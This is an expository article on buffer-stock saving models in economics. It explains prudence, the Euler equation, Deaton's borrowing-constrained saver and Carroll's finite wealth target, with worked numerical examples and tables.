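# Buffer-stock saving models and why precautionary wealth targets stay finite

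## The saving problem and the terms it uses

Buffer-stock saving models describe a person whose future income is uncertain and who must decide each period how much to spend and how much to save. She would rather spend sooner than later, but she also fears having almost nothing to spend after a run of bad luck. Economists call the first motive impatience and the second prudence, and the wealth she keeps out of prudence is her buffer stock. The models grew out of work on household behaviour, and they help explain why people often spend a sizeable part of a windfall soon after it arrives yet keep some savings.

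In buffer-stock models, wealth tends to settle near a finite level, called the wealth target, if the saver is impatient enough. The precautionary motive alone sets no obvious limit on wealth, because an extra unit of savings makes a bad year a little easier to bear however rich the saver is. Whether wealth settles near a target depends on how this motive compares with impatience at different levels of wealth, and comparing them requires an exact statement of the saving problem.

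### Cash on hand, consumption and assets

Time runs in periods, say years. The saver begins each year with cash on hand, m, which is everything she could spend that year, old savings and new income together. She consumes an amount c and carries the rest forward as assets, a. Over the year each unit of assets turns into R units, where R is the return factor (1.04 means a return of 4 percent), and then new income y arrives. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, lay out the accounting in steps that come down to two lines, which together make up the budget equation:

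aₜ = mₜ − cₜ

mₜ₊₁ = R·aₜ + yₜ₊₁

Someone with 100 in cash on hand who consumes c = 80 carries a = 20 forward, and at R = 1.04 she starts the next year with 20.8 plus that year's income, y. If a is negative, she has borrowed. The problem is hard because she has to choose c before she learns next year's y.

A saver's income is subject to two kinds of shock. A permanent shock, such as a promotion, changes her income for good, while a transitory shock, such as a one-off bonus or a few months without work, affects it only that year. Permanent income is what she would earn in a year with no transitory shock. Economists usually measure wealth as a ratio to permanent income, because savings of 10,000 protect someone who earns 20,000 a year much better than someone who earns 200,000.

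Her preferences enter through a utility function u(c), in which each further unit of consumption adds less than the one before. Utility one year ahead counts for β as much as utility now, utility two years ahead for β², and so on; β is the discount factor. She chooses consumption so as to make the expected value of

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

as large as possible. At β = 0.96, which Carroll (2001), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, describes as a traditional choice in macroeconomics, utility ten years away counts for about two thirds of utility today.

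Most of this literature uses one family of utility functions, in which marginal utility (the gain in utility from one more unit of consumption) equals c to the power −γ, where c is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. Doubling consumption halves marginal utility when γ = 1, the case where utility is the logarithm of consumption, and cuts it to a quarter when γ = 2. In Carroll's example, a person with γ = 2 is indifferent between a sure $66,666 and an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. He considers values of γ from 1 to 5 plausible.

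### The Euler equation

Suppose the saver has a plan and considers consuming one unit less today. She loses today's marginal utility, u′(cₜ). Next year she has R more units to spend, each of them adds u′(cₜ₊₁), and she weights that gain by β. She does not know cₜ₊₁ yet, because it depends on income, so she has to average over the incomes that might arrive. If the gain exceeds the loss she should save more, and if it falls short she should save less. At the best plan the two are equal:

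u′(cₜ) = βR·E[u′(cₜ₊₁)]

where E stands for the average over possible incomes. This is the Euler equation. It holds for a saver who can move consumption in both directions; a person who wants to borrow and cannot may find today's marginal utility stuck above the right-hand side.

Almost everything about precautionary saving follows from the fact that this condition averages marginal utilities rather than consumption levels. A risk that leaves average consumption unchanged affects saving only if it changes average marginal utility.

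### Two benchmarks without precaution

Take the risk away first. With next year's income certain, the Euler equation and the family of utility functions above give a simple rule for the growth of consumption:

cₜ₊₁ / cₜ = (βR)^(1/γ)

A saver has absolute impatience if βR is below 1. Her planned consumption then falls from year to year, because the return on waiting does not make up for her dislike of it. With β = 0.96, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, the ratio of next year's planned consumption to this year's is 0.9992, so consumption would fall by less than a tenth of a percent a year. Absolute impatience does not take account of income growth, which also affects whether people want to borrow. A person with βR = 1 whose earnings will rise steeply wants level consumption, so she has to borrow against her future earnings. A second notion, growth impatience, therefore compares desired consumption growth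 with income growth.

Under certainty, the saver adds her financial wealth to the present value of her future earnings and consumes a fixed fraction of the total each year. A unit of wealth affects her consumption equally whether it is money in the bank or the present value of wages she will earn in 2050. The fraction is small. In Carroll's simplest case, with no discounting, interest or further income, a person with at least 20 years to live spreads any extra unit evenly over her remaining years. Her marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra unit that she spends at once, is therefore 1/20 or less.

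The other benchmark keeps the risk but gives the saver quadratic utility, which makes marginal utility linear in consumption. If marginal utility is 200 − c, it equals 100 when the saver is certain to consume 100 next year. With an even chance of consuming 50 or 150, it will be either 150 or 50, which also averages 100. The bad outcome raises marginal utility by as much as the good outcome lowers it, so the risk doesn't change expected marginal utility in the Euler equation, and saving stays the same. Economists call this certainty equivalence because the saver acts as if she were sure of receiving the average.

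The consumer's utility function is concave, so she dislikes the risk and would pay to be rid of it. But she does not save more because of it, which means risk aversion alone is not enough to produce precautionary saving.

Quadratic utility is an unrealistic description of people's preferences. In the example, consumption beyond 200 makes the person worse off, and, as Carroll points out, quadratic utility also implies that people become more averse to risk as they get richer. Economists used it because it gives an explicit formula for optimal consumption. Nobody had found such a formula for random labour income and a plausible utility function, and it appears that none exists.

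### Prudence

The quadratic case lacks curvature in marginal utility. If marginal utility is convex, steeper at low consumption than at high, then a bad draw raises it by more than an equally large good draw lowers it. Risk therefore raises the right-hand side of the Euler equation, and the saver restores equality by consuming less now. Precautionary saving is the amount saved beyond what the saver would save if the same expected income were certain.

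Marginal utility is the first derivative of utility. Its slope is the second derivative, and it is convex when the third derivative is positive. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, and Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, established the link between that third derivative and saving. Sandmo's article begins with a passage from Alfred Marshall about a peasant who saves a little wealth and loses it to a stronger man, which discourages his neighbours from saving. The risk in that passage is to the savings themselves, whereas in buffer-stock models it is to income, and people can draw on their savings when income falls.

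Leland and Sandmo settled the direction of the effect. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, found a way to measure its strength. He noticed that the theory of precautionary saving is the theory of risk aversion over again, with the negative of marginal utility in the place of utility. Economists measure absolute risk aversion by −u″/u′. Moving each derivative up by one gives

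absolute prudence = −u‴/u″

Kimball chose the word "prudence" to suggest "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty", whereas risk aversion is how much one dislikes the uncertainty. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/c. It is always positive, so these savers are always prudent, but it falls as consumption rises.

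Kimball defines the precautionary premium as the certain loss of future income that would change saving by as much as an income risk does. For a small risk, the premium is roughly half the variance of income times Kimball's index of absolute prudence.

### A worked example

Take two periods, logarithmic utility and R = 1. The saver has 100 now. Next period she receives 50 or 150 with equal chance, after which the story ends and she spends whatever she has. If she saves s, the Euler equation is

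1/(100 − s) = β · ½ · [1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)]

Let β = 1, so that she is not impatient. If next period's income were certain to be 100, she would consume 100 in each period and save nothing. Suppose she still saves nothing when income is risky. Her marginal utility is 1/100 = 0.01 today, and next period it is 0.02 after the bad draw and 0.0067 after the good one, averaging 0.0133. An extra unit of consumption is therefore worth a third more on average next period than it is now, so she should save some of her income. Solving the equation gives s = 11.2.

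Now let β = 0.75. If her future income were certain to be 100, this saver would borrow 14.3, consuming 114.3 now and 85.7 later. Carroll (1992), in *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving*, calls people "impatient" when they would like to borrow against future income if it were certain. When her income is risky, the average marginal utility of 0.0133 times 0.75 equals 0.01, which is today's marginal utility at zero saving. Her prudence therefore offsets her impatience, and she neither saves nor borrows.

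Kimball's premium gives the same answer. It is approximately half the variance of her income times her absolute prudence, and the formula is exact for log utility with two equally likely outcomes. At zero saving, her consumption next period averages 100, her absolute prudence there is 2/100, and the variance of her income is 2,500, so the premium is ½ × 2,500 × 0.02 = 25. She therefore saves as if she were sure of receiving 75. She would pay only 13.4 to avoid the gamble, because a certain 86.6 gives her the same expected utility as an even chance of 50 or 150. The risk thus affects her saving more than her dislike of it would suggest. Kimball proved that this holds whenever absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, as most economists think it does.

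Solving the same equation for other amounts of cash on hand shows how the effect of the risk varies with wealth. Negative numbers represent borrowing.

| Cash on hand | β | Saving if next income is a certain 100 | Saving if next income is 50 or 150 | Precautionary saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 0.75 | −35.7 | −18.2 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 | −14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 28.6 | 38.9 | 10.3 |

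The impatient saver with 200 saves with or without the risk, since she has far more now than she expects next period. But the risk adds only 10.3 to her saving, compared with 17.5 for the saver with 50. The precautionary motive weakens as wealth grows and impatience does not, so a wealth target becomes possible when both affect saving year after year. Two periods are too few to show a target, because the saver has no reason to leave anything behind at the end.

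### How the models came about

Friedman (1957), in *A Theory of the Consumption Function*, treated wealth partly as an "emergency reserve" against uncertain income, but he did not derive this behaviour from a formal problem of maximizing utility. The formal models that followed were mostly the two benchmarks above, which left the reserve out. In the 1970s several theorists studied the saving problem with income risk included. Economists still call it the income fluctuation problem, after the title of a 1976 article by Jack Schechtman, whose analysis Schechtman and Escudero (1977) extended in *Some results on "an income fluctuation problem"*. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, trace this work to attempts to make Friedman's hypothesis precise. Schechtman's 1976 article dealt with a saver who does not discount the future, earns no interest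 and cannot borrow. As the horizon lengthens, that saver's consumption settles at average income, while her assets grow without bound. Bewley's 1977 version allowed discounting, but his result concerned savers whose β approaches 1. Neither result covered a saver with a fixed degree of impatience, for whom no formula for optimal consumption was available. Faster computers allowed Stephen Zeldes, from his 1984 thesis onwards, to calculate optimal consumption numerically under realistic income risk. Angus Deaton then studied impatient savers who cannot borrow, and in 1991 he gave buffer-stock saving its name. A year later Carroll showed by simulation that impatience and prudence together can produce a target for wealth even without a ban on borrowing.

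## Deaton's model: an impatient saver who cannot borrow

*Saving and Liquidity Constraints* (Deaton 1991) studies a saver who would like to borrow but cannot. Many people in rich and poor countries are in that position. American households also held much less wealth than the standard theory of the time implied. The working-paper version (Deaton 1989) cites surveys that put the median household's wealth, excluding housing and pension rights, at around $1,000. Households without stocks, bonds or even a bank account accounted for nearly 30 percent of all consumption. A theory of such people has to explain why they save anything and why they save so little.

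### The ban on borrowing

Deaton's saver has the usual budget equation, but her assets can never be negative, so she can never consume more than her cash on hand. Her income varies independently from year to year, between a positive floor and a finite ceiling. She is prudent and absolutely impatient (βR below 1).

In the main example, the saver earns 100 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The interest rate is 5 percent (R = 1.05), her relative risk aversion is γ = 3, and she discounts the future at 10 percent a year (β = 1/1.10, or about 0.91), so βR is about 0.95.

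If her income were guaranteed to be 100 every year and she could borrow freely, she would consume about 131 in the first year and 1.5 percent less each year after that, going into debt early on and repaying it later. If she could not borrow, she would spend whatever savings she started with and then live on exactly 100 a year. So any savings she still holds in the long run when her income is uncertain must be due to that uncertainty.

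The ban changes the Euler equation to

u′(cₜ) = max{ u′(mₜ), βR·E[u′(cₜ₊₁)] }

Today's marginal utility is the larger of two terms. The first, u′(mₜ), is her marginal utility if she spends all her cash. The second is the value of saving one more unit, as in the ordinary Euler equation. If the first term is larger, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to her today than next year even after she has spent all her cash. She would like to borrow but can't, so she spends everything. If the second term is larger, she saves until today's marginal utility rises to equal it. The second term averages over next year's possible draws, including bad ones that would leave her wanting to borrow again.

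The ban on borrowing also gives her a reason to save, because she can't borrow her way through a bad year and has to prepare for it beforehand. Deaton found that even a saver with linear marginal utility, who would do no precautionary saving if she could borrow, would hold assets in his model, though much less often than a prudent saver does.

### The threshold

Deaton computed the best spending rule numerically, working backwards from the last year of the saver's life, when she spends everything. He then found her best rule for the year before, then for the year before that, and so on. Because βR is below 1, these rules converge to the solution for a saver with no final year. Each calculation took 5 to 20 minutes on a personal computer of the time.

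The resulting rule has a threshold. When her cash on hand is below it, she spends everything and starts the next year with no savings. Above it she saves part of what she has, and the share she saves of each extra unit rises with her cash on hand. Deaton plotted this rule without printing the threshold, but solving the model approximately with his numbers puts it at about 97:

| Cash on hand | Consumption | Savings carried forward | Income that would keep cash on hand the same next year |
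|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 97 | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| 105 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 110 | 102 | 8 | 102 |
| 120 | 105 | 15 | 104 |

At the threshold the two terms of the Euler equation are equal. If her income were a certain 100, the threshold would be 101.6, because an impatient person with slightly more than 100 in hand would rather spend the extra now. Income risk raises the value of saving and lowers the threshold by nearly 5, so she saves a little even in some years when her cash on hand is below her average income.

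This kind of threshold does not require a fixed interest rate. *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk* (2018) proves that the borrowing limit binds exactly when wealth is below a threshold in a model where both income and the return on savings are uncertain.

### How much she holds and what it buys her

Deaton simulated 200 years of this saver's life. The standard deviation of her consumption was 4.9, about half that of her income, and her assets were usually below 10, or a tenth of a year's income. Deaton's 1992 paper on less developed countries, *Household Saving in LDCs*, gives average assets of 7 for the same example. Such small assets can smooth her consumption this much because her income draws are independent. After a year in which she earns 90, she can expect 100 again the next year, so she has a shortfall of only 10 to cover.

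Her assets repeatedly fall to zero, although she holds some in most years. With a threshold of 97, a saver who has just run out will spend everything again next year if her income is below 97, which has a 38 percent chance of happening. If she carries 10 forward instead, she will spend everything only if her income is below 86.5, and the chance of that is about 9 percent.

Saving prevents very high consumption better than it prevents very low consumption. She can always save the surplus from a very good year, but if two bad years come in a row, the first may use up her savings. In Deaton's words, "Optimal smoothing cannot do much against a series of bad harvests." Her consumption therefore has deep downward spikes but no upward spikes of the same size. During the downward spikes, she would borrow at very high interest rates if she could. Deaton calculated that about once every twenty years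 she would accept a rate of 30 percent, and that rates well over 100 percent are possible.

Deaton also tried letting the saver borrow up to 10 from a moneylender at 25 percent interest. She rarely borrowed, but her worst years became noticeably milder and she held fewer assets, because she no longer had to rely on savings alone.

She holds a larger buffer if she is more prudent or her income is more uncertain. If her main risk is losing her job, so that most years are normal and a few are very bad, she may save enough that she almost never runs out.

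### Why her assets cannot keep growing

The last column of the table shows why the buffer stays finite. By the budget equation, her cash on hand rises only if

yₜ₊₁ > mₜ − R·(mₜ − cₜ)

The right-hand side is the income she needs to keep her cash on hand unchanged. When she has 105, she needs about 100, which is her average income, so she can expect no change. When she has 120, she needs about 104. When she is very rich, she spends about 6 percent of each extra unit of cash on hand and earns 5 percent interest on what she saves, so each extra unit raises the income she needs by about 0.015. Because this increase never shrinks to zero, the income she needs eventually exceeds the highest income she could draw. Beyond that point, her cash on hand must fall whatever income she draws.

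This ceiling can be very high. Even if she could never earn more than 130, her cash on hand could pass 500 before it had to stop rising, though that would take decades of exceptionally good years. Average years, rather than the ceiling, usually keep her savings below 10, because they are common and lower her cash on hand whenever it is above 105.

Stachurski and Toda (2018), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, proved a more general version of the result. They showed that when βR is below 1, cash on hand satisfies

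mₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ·mₜ + yₜ₊₁

once m is large enough, where ρ is a number below 1. Each year therefore carries forward only a fraction of a large fortune, and the effect of any one lucky draw dies out. If income has a finite ceiling, so does wealth. If income has no ceiling, neither need wealth, but very large fortunes are then no more common, relative to their size, than the tail of the income distribution allows. In a further treatment of the problem, *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* (2019), the proofs establish that expected wealth stays bounded over time and that a stationary distribution exists.

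For these results, Stachurski and Toda require both that the saver is impatient and that her relative risk aversion does not grow without limit as she gets richer. Schechtman and Escudero had already found that the argument can fail for exponential utility, which violates the second condition. With exponential utility, absolute prudence is the same at every level of wealth, so a rich saver does as much precautionary saving against a given risk as a poor one. The income she needs to keep her wealth constant then levels off as she gets richer, and if it levels off below her highest possible income, her wealth can go on rising. In Deaton's example, her absolute prudence falls as she consumes more, and her impatience eventually outweighs her precautionary motive.

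### When bad years come in runs

The independent draws suit a farmer whose harvest depends on the weather better than they suit an employee, whose bad year often leads to another. Deaton therefore let part of each year's departure from average income carry over to the next. For this exercise he used an interest rate of 2 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and γ = 2. The simulations gave these results:

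| Share of the departure that carries over | Standard deviation of income | Standard deviation of consumption | Consumption relative to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 0.94 |

Saving removes half of the variation in consumption when income shocks don't carry over from one year to the next, but almost none when nine tenths of each shock carries over. If income falls 10 below average, the saver loses 10 in total in the first case, but can expect to lose 100 in the second, counting the first year. To smooth the larger loss, she would need many times more savings and would have to hold them for longer. Because she is impatient, every year she holds them delays consumption that she would rather have had earlier.

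She also has fewer chances to build the stock. When her income is low, she expects it to stay low, so she saves more out of a given amount of cash on hand than someone with a high income would. But if her cash on hand is already very low, she spends all of it and has no savings for the bad years she expects.

A negative correlation has the opposite effect. Deaton's example is a farmer of tree crops, for whom a heavy harvest tends to precede a light one. The farmer should save part of the income from a good crop to make up for the poor one likely to follow.

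### Random-walk income

In the extreme case, every change in income is permanent. Income then follows a random walk, in which next year's income is this year's multiplied by a random growth factor G, and nothing pulls it back towards an average. Deaton's saver then ends up with no buffer.

Suppose she has no savings and consumes her whole income. Her marginal utility next year will then be this year's multiplied by G^(−γ). Saving a first unit is not worth it as long as

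βR·E[G^(−γ)] < 1

This condition does not depend on her income level, so if she does not want to save when her income is low, a higher income does not change that. Once her assets reach zero, they stay there, and she consumes exactly what she earns.

A good draw brings her closer to what she would already be consuming if she could borrow, so she spends it. A bad draw leaves her permanently poorer, but it doesn't make her expect a further fall, and savings would only delay the cut in her consumption. Deaton proved this result for a saver whose assets are already zero. He could not prove that a saver who starts with assets must always run them down, but he conjectured it because assets ran out within a few years in every simulation he tried.

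The condition also limits income risk. With the interest rate, discount rate and γ used in the table above, and income as likely to rise as to fall, the standard deviation of yearly income growth must be below about 12 percent. Above that, even a saver with no assets wants to put something aside. If she expects her income to grow by 2 percent a year, her desire to borrow is stronger, and the limit rises to about 19 percent.

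### What Deaton thought the model explained

Deaton claimed that the model accounts for several facts that the theory of saving for retirement explains badly. Most households hold few liquid assets, and their consumption is smoother than their income from year to year but follows it closely over longer periods. He thought the version with independent income draws came closest to describing farmers in poor countries.

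Deaton first tried to explain total saving in the United States by treating the country as one saver who cannot borrow and who receives all of its labour income, but the model's predictions did not match actual saving. If that income is a random walk, the saver holds no wealth. If good years tend to follow good years, she spends everything in a boom, because she expects her income to rise further, and starts to save when a slump begins, because she expects it to fall.

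Individual incomes are much more erratic than national income, and many of the changes are temporary. Deaton simulated 1,000 households that shared a small income shock and also had larger permanent and transitory shocks of their own. Buffer stocks reappeared because each household now had temporary losses to protect itself against. The households' combined saving rose slightly in good times. As other economists had found in real data, consumption growth was negatively related to past income growth for single households and positively related to it for all households combined.

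These results depend on how much risk Deaton assumed households face. An earlier estimate from American earnings data put the standard deviation of the yearly shock at 23.5 percent. Deaton thought errors in recorded income had inflated this estimate, so he used 10 and 15 percent instead. At 23.5 percent, he wrote, precaution alone would make most people save heavily when young, and a ban on borrowing would hardly affect them.

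Deaton's evidence from household surveys was mixed. In rural Côte d'Ivoire, households that held more cash at the end of 1985 tended to consume more in 1986, after controlling for their 1985 consumption, as one would expect if people use cash as a buffer. In the following year's data, the relation was no longer significant in any region. Deaton concluded that the theories he had examined were useful but that the evidence did not strongly support any of them.

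Deaton did not think the model describes everyone. Some households can borrow, and many Americans with few financial assets own a house or have pension rights, neither of which the model includes. Most importantly, it leaves out patient people. Deaton suspected that they are a minority who do a disproportionate share of the saving and own much of the wealth. An infinitely lived saver with βR above 1 would accumulate assets indefinitely, and in the long run her labour income would hardly matter to her.

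## Carroll's model: how a wealth target arises and what sets its size

Deaton did not let his saver borrow, and he found that she holds no buffer if every change in her income is permanent. In his 1992 article, Carroll allowed borrowing and gave the saver both permanent and transitory income shocks, because American households seem to face both. She still keeps a buffer, and the ratio of her wealth to her permanent income tends to return to a particular value.

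### Income that can fall to zero

Carroll estimated income risk from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. For 1,238 households, he compared income in each year from 1976 to 1985 with the household's average over those years. He excluded returns on wealth from income but included a spouse's earnings and public benefits. Income was less than a tenth of the household's average in 81 of the 12,380 yearly observations, or 0.65 percent.

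Some earlier researchers had dismissed such collapses in income as reporting errors. Carroll went back to the raw data and found that, except among the self-employed, an event such as unemployment or injury had usually occurred in the same year or just before. When he also excluded households whose marital status had changed, income had mostly recovered within a year. He therefore treated the collapses as transitory and gave the saver in his model a 0.5 percent chance each year of earning nothing.

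In all other years she faces ordinary permanent and transitory shocks, each with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The survey pointed to roughly 15 percent, but Carroll wanted to allow for errors in reported income and preferred to understate the risk. With P for permanent income, her income develops as follows:

Pₜ₊₁ = Gₜ₊₁·Pₜ

yₜ₊₁ = ξₜ₊₁·Pₜ₊₁

The growth factor G combines expected growth with the permanent shock, so it is random. The transitory shock ξ averages 1 and is occasionally 0.

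### Why she never borrows

If the saver reaches the last year of her life with no savings, there is a 0.5 percent chance that she will earn nothing and so consume nothing. When γ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a tiny chance of consuming nothing outweighs anything she could gain by spending more beforehand. She therefore always carries some savings into her last year.

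The same reasoning applies one year earlier. If she entered her second-to-last year with no savings and then earned nothing, she would have nothing to eat and nothing to carry forward, so she makes sure to enter that year with savings too. The same argument holds for every earlier year, so she never borrows. This limit applies to her net worth, so she can still have a mortgage on a house that is worth more than the loan.

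Economists call this a natural borrowing constraint, a term Carroll and Shanker trace to a 1994 article by Aiyagari. They call a ban like Deaton's artificial, because it rules out even loans the saver could certainly repay. The natural limit is the present value of the lowest income she could have. If she were sure of receiving at least 30 a year forever and the interest rate were 4 percent, she could owe up to 750 and still be certain of paying the interest. She would owe less than that limit for the same reason Carroll's saver stays above zero.

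Carroll conceded that the assumption that income could fall to zero and stay there is somewhat artificial. But a higher floor on income mostly shifts the buffer downwards. In simulations for his 2001 article on the consumption function, Carroll assumed that income never falls below half its permanent level. When people could not borrow, their average wealth was 0.28 years of income. When they could owe up to 0.3 years of income, average wealth fell to −0.03, a drop almost exactly equal to the amount they could borrow. Their average MPC was 0.36 in both cases. Carroll also notes that as the chance of zero income approaches zero, behaviour in his model becomes identical to behaviour under a ban on borrowing.

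### One ratio in place of two amounts

When utility has constant relative risk aversion, the share of her cash on hand that a saver should spend depends only on the ratio of her cash on hand to her permanent income. Suppose we double her cash on hand, her permanent income, and her consumption today and in every possible future. Each marginal utility in the Euler equation is then multiplied by the same number, 2^(−γ), so the equation still holds. A saver with twice the cash on hand and twice the permanent income should therefore consume twice as much, which leaves the share she spends unchanged.

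From here on, m, c and a stand for ratios to permanent income, so m = 1.5 means resources worth eighteen months of it. In ratios, the budget equation is

mₜ₊₁ = (R/Gₜ₊₁)·aₜ + ξₜ₊₁

Dividing by G lowers the saver's wealth ratio when she gets a raise, even though she has lost no money. If she has savings of 60 and her permanent income rises from 100 to 120, the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

Dividing by permanent income also greatly reduced the computation. Carroll could calculate optimal consumption for a single list of values of m instead of a grid of combinations of cash and permanent income. Without this and a few similar tricks, the computers of the 1980s could not have solved the problem.

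### Where the target lies

The target is the value of m at which the saver expects m to be the same next year. Write k for the average of R/G. Since ξ averages 1, the target satisfies

k·(m − c(m)) + 1 = m

Solving for consumption gives the amount she would have to spend to expect no change:

break-even consumption = 1 + (1 − 1/k)·(m − 1)

This is a straight line, nearly flat because k is close to 1. *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Permanent Income* (Carroll, 2001) uses a typical set of numbers, with R = 1.04, β = 0.96, γ = 3, income growth of 3 percent and the income shocks described above. These give a k of about 1.02, so break-even consumption rises by only about 0.02 for each extra unit of m. She expects m to rise if she spends less than the break-even amount and to fall if she spends more.

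Her actual consumption starts below this line. When m is close to zero, she cannot consume anything near 1, because she never spends more than she has. As m rises, consumption increases quickly at first and then more slowly, so the consumption function is concave. An extra unit of resources lets a poor saver spend more both because she has more money and because she has less to fear from a bad year and can save less as a precaution. For a rich saver, the second effect almost disappears. Carroll and Kimball proved in 1996 that income risk makes the consumption function concave for nearly all commonly used utility functions.

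However rich she is, she spends at least as much of an extra unit as she would if her income were certain. That share is 1 − (βR)^(1/γ)/R, or about 0.039 with these numbers. Because this is more than 0.02, the slope of the break-even line, her consumption must eventually rise above the line. It can cross only once, because a concave curve that starts below a straight line and ends above it cannot cross back. The crossing is the target, because to the left of it she spends less than the break-even amount and expects her ratio to rise, while to the right she spends more and expects it to fall.

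Impatience affects the comparison of 0.039 with 0.02 because a more patient saver spends less of each extra unit when she is rich. If she spends too little, a crossing is not guaranteed. Carroll and Shanker call the condition that guarantees a crossing "strong growth impatience".

New shocks constantly push an individual saver's wealth away from her target, so it does not settle there. The average across a group of such savers is still close to the target. With the numbers above, the target for assets is 0.60 years of permanent income, and Carroll's simulated population holds 0.62 on average.

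### How large Carroll's targets are

Carroll's main calibration in 1992 had an interest rate of zero, income growth of 2 percent, a discount rate of 10 percent (β of about 0.91) and γ = 3. The target was then 0.44 years of permanent income, counting savings before the year's income arrives. He varied one assumption at a time:

| What Carroll varied | Values | Target, in years of permanent income |
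|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of zero income | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | 0.26, 0.44, 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of transitory shocks | 0, 10%, 15% | 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 |
| Standard deviation of permanent shocks | 0, 10%, 15% | 0.39, 0.44, 0.57 |
| Interest rate | 0, 2%, 4% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.53 |
| Income growth | 0, 2%, 4% | 0.60, 0.44, 0.37 |
| Discount rate | 5%, 10%, 15% | 0.54, 0.44, 0.38 |
| Relative risk aversion γ | 1, 3, 5 | 0.06, 0.44, 0.88 |

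The risk of rare disasters accounts for much of the buffer. Removing the ordinary transitory shocks lowers the target by only 0.02, but cutting the chance of zero income from 0.5 to 0.1 percent lowers it by 0.18. The interest rate has little effect on the target, whereas standard models of saving for retirement imply that people save a lot more when it rises.

Risk aversion (γ) matters most. Many empirical estimates put it at 5 or higher, but Carroll thought this value produced unreasonably large savings and settled on 3 after some experimentation. His target of about five months' income agrees with the financial-planning guide he quotes, which recommends four to six months' pay in liquid assets, but this is only weak support because the target partly reflects what he considered reasonable.

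The target also rises when people think they are more likely to lose their income. If the chance of zero income rises from 0.5 to 1 percent, the target rises from 0.44 to 0.56. Consumption drops sharply in the first year, then recovers as wealth builds up. The saving rate jumps and then falls back, but it ends slightly higher than before because it takes more saving to keep a larger stock of wealth growing as fast as income. At the target, the saving rate is roughly the growth rate times the target, or 0.9 percent of income before the change and 1.1 percent after it. Carroll used this mechanism to help explain why American consumers spent so little in the weak recovery of the early 1990s.

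These small targets depend on savers being clearly impatient. In his article on the consumption function, Carroll used β = 0.96, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, and simulated average wealth was 0.43 years of income when income grew by 3 percent a year. Without income growth, it rose to 2.26 years of income, because those savers have almost no impatience to offset their prudence.

When Carroll used a realistic lifetime path of earnings, in which income does not grow steadily until death, people in the model behaved like buffer-stock savers until about age 50 and then began to save substantial amounts for retirement.

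### A target with an exact formula

Carroll had to compute these targets numerically, but there is a formula for the target when the risk is permanent job loss. Suppose a worker has logarithmic utility and earns 1 in each year she has a job. Each year she loses the job with probability q and never earns again. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, built a model around this risk so that other economists could study precautionary saving without heavy computation. Carroll and Jeanne (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Precautionary Reserves, Net Foreign Assets*, used a version of it to study why countries accumulate foreign assets.

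Start with a worker who has just lost her job. She faces no further risk, and with logarithmic utility she consumes a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each year. If she carried assets a out of her last year in work, she now has R·a and consumes (1 − β)·R·a. While she is employed, her Euler equation therefore averages over two outcomes:

1/cₜ = βR·[ (1 − q)/cₜ₊₁ + q/((1 − β)·R·aₜ) ]

Here cₜ₊₁ is what she consumes next year if she keeps her job. At the target, her consumption and assets stay constant for as long as she is employed. Setting cₜ₊₁ equal to cₜ and rearranging gives

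c/a = (1 − β)·[1 − βR(1 − q)] / (βq)

To keep her assets constant, she must also spend exactly her wage and her interest, so c = 1 + (R − 1)·a. Substituting this into the previous line and simplifying leaves

a* = 1 / { (1 − βR)·[1 + (1 − β)/(βq)] }

Carroll and Jeanne's more general formula reduces to this one when utility is logarithmic, income does not grow and nobody dies, except that they count wealth after interest, as R·a*. This target differs slightly from Carroll's because it is the level of wealth that a worker reaches if she stays employed. At that level, if she accounts for the chance q of losing her wage, she expects to have slightly less wealth next year.

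With R = 1.02 and q = 0.05, so that a job lasts 20 years on average, the formula gives these results:

| β | βR | Target assets a*, in years of income | Consumption while employed | Consumption in the first year after job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.918 | 3.8 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| 0.93 | 0.949 | 7.8 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.96 | 0.979 | 26.2 | 1.52 | 1.07 |
| 0.97 | 0.989 | 58.3 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
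| 0.98 | 0.9996 | 1,775 | 36.5 | 36.2 |

The last two columns show how the target depends on impatience. Let d be the proportion by which her consumption in work exceeds her consumption after losing the job. At the target, the Euler equation becomes βR·(1 + q·d) = 1. At β = 0.90, d is 1.79, so she accepts a cut in consumption of almost two thirds if she loses her job. At β = 0.96, d is only 0.42. As βR approaches 1, she accepts almost no cut. Without a job she would have only her savings to live on, so her wage must already be a negligible part of her resources, which requires her target to grow without limit.

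A higher risk of job loss also raises the target, but impatience limits this effect. However large q is, a* stays below 1/(1 − βR), which is 48 years of income at β = 0.96.

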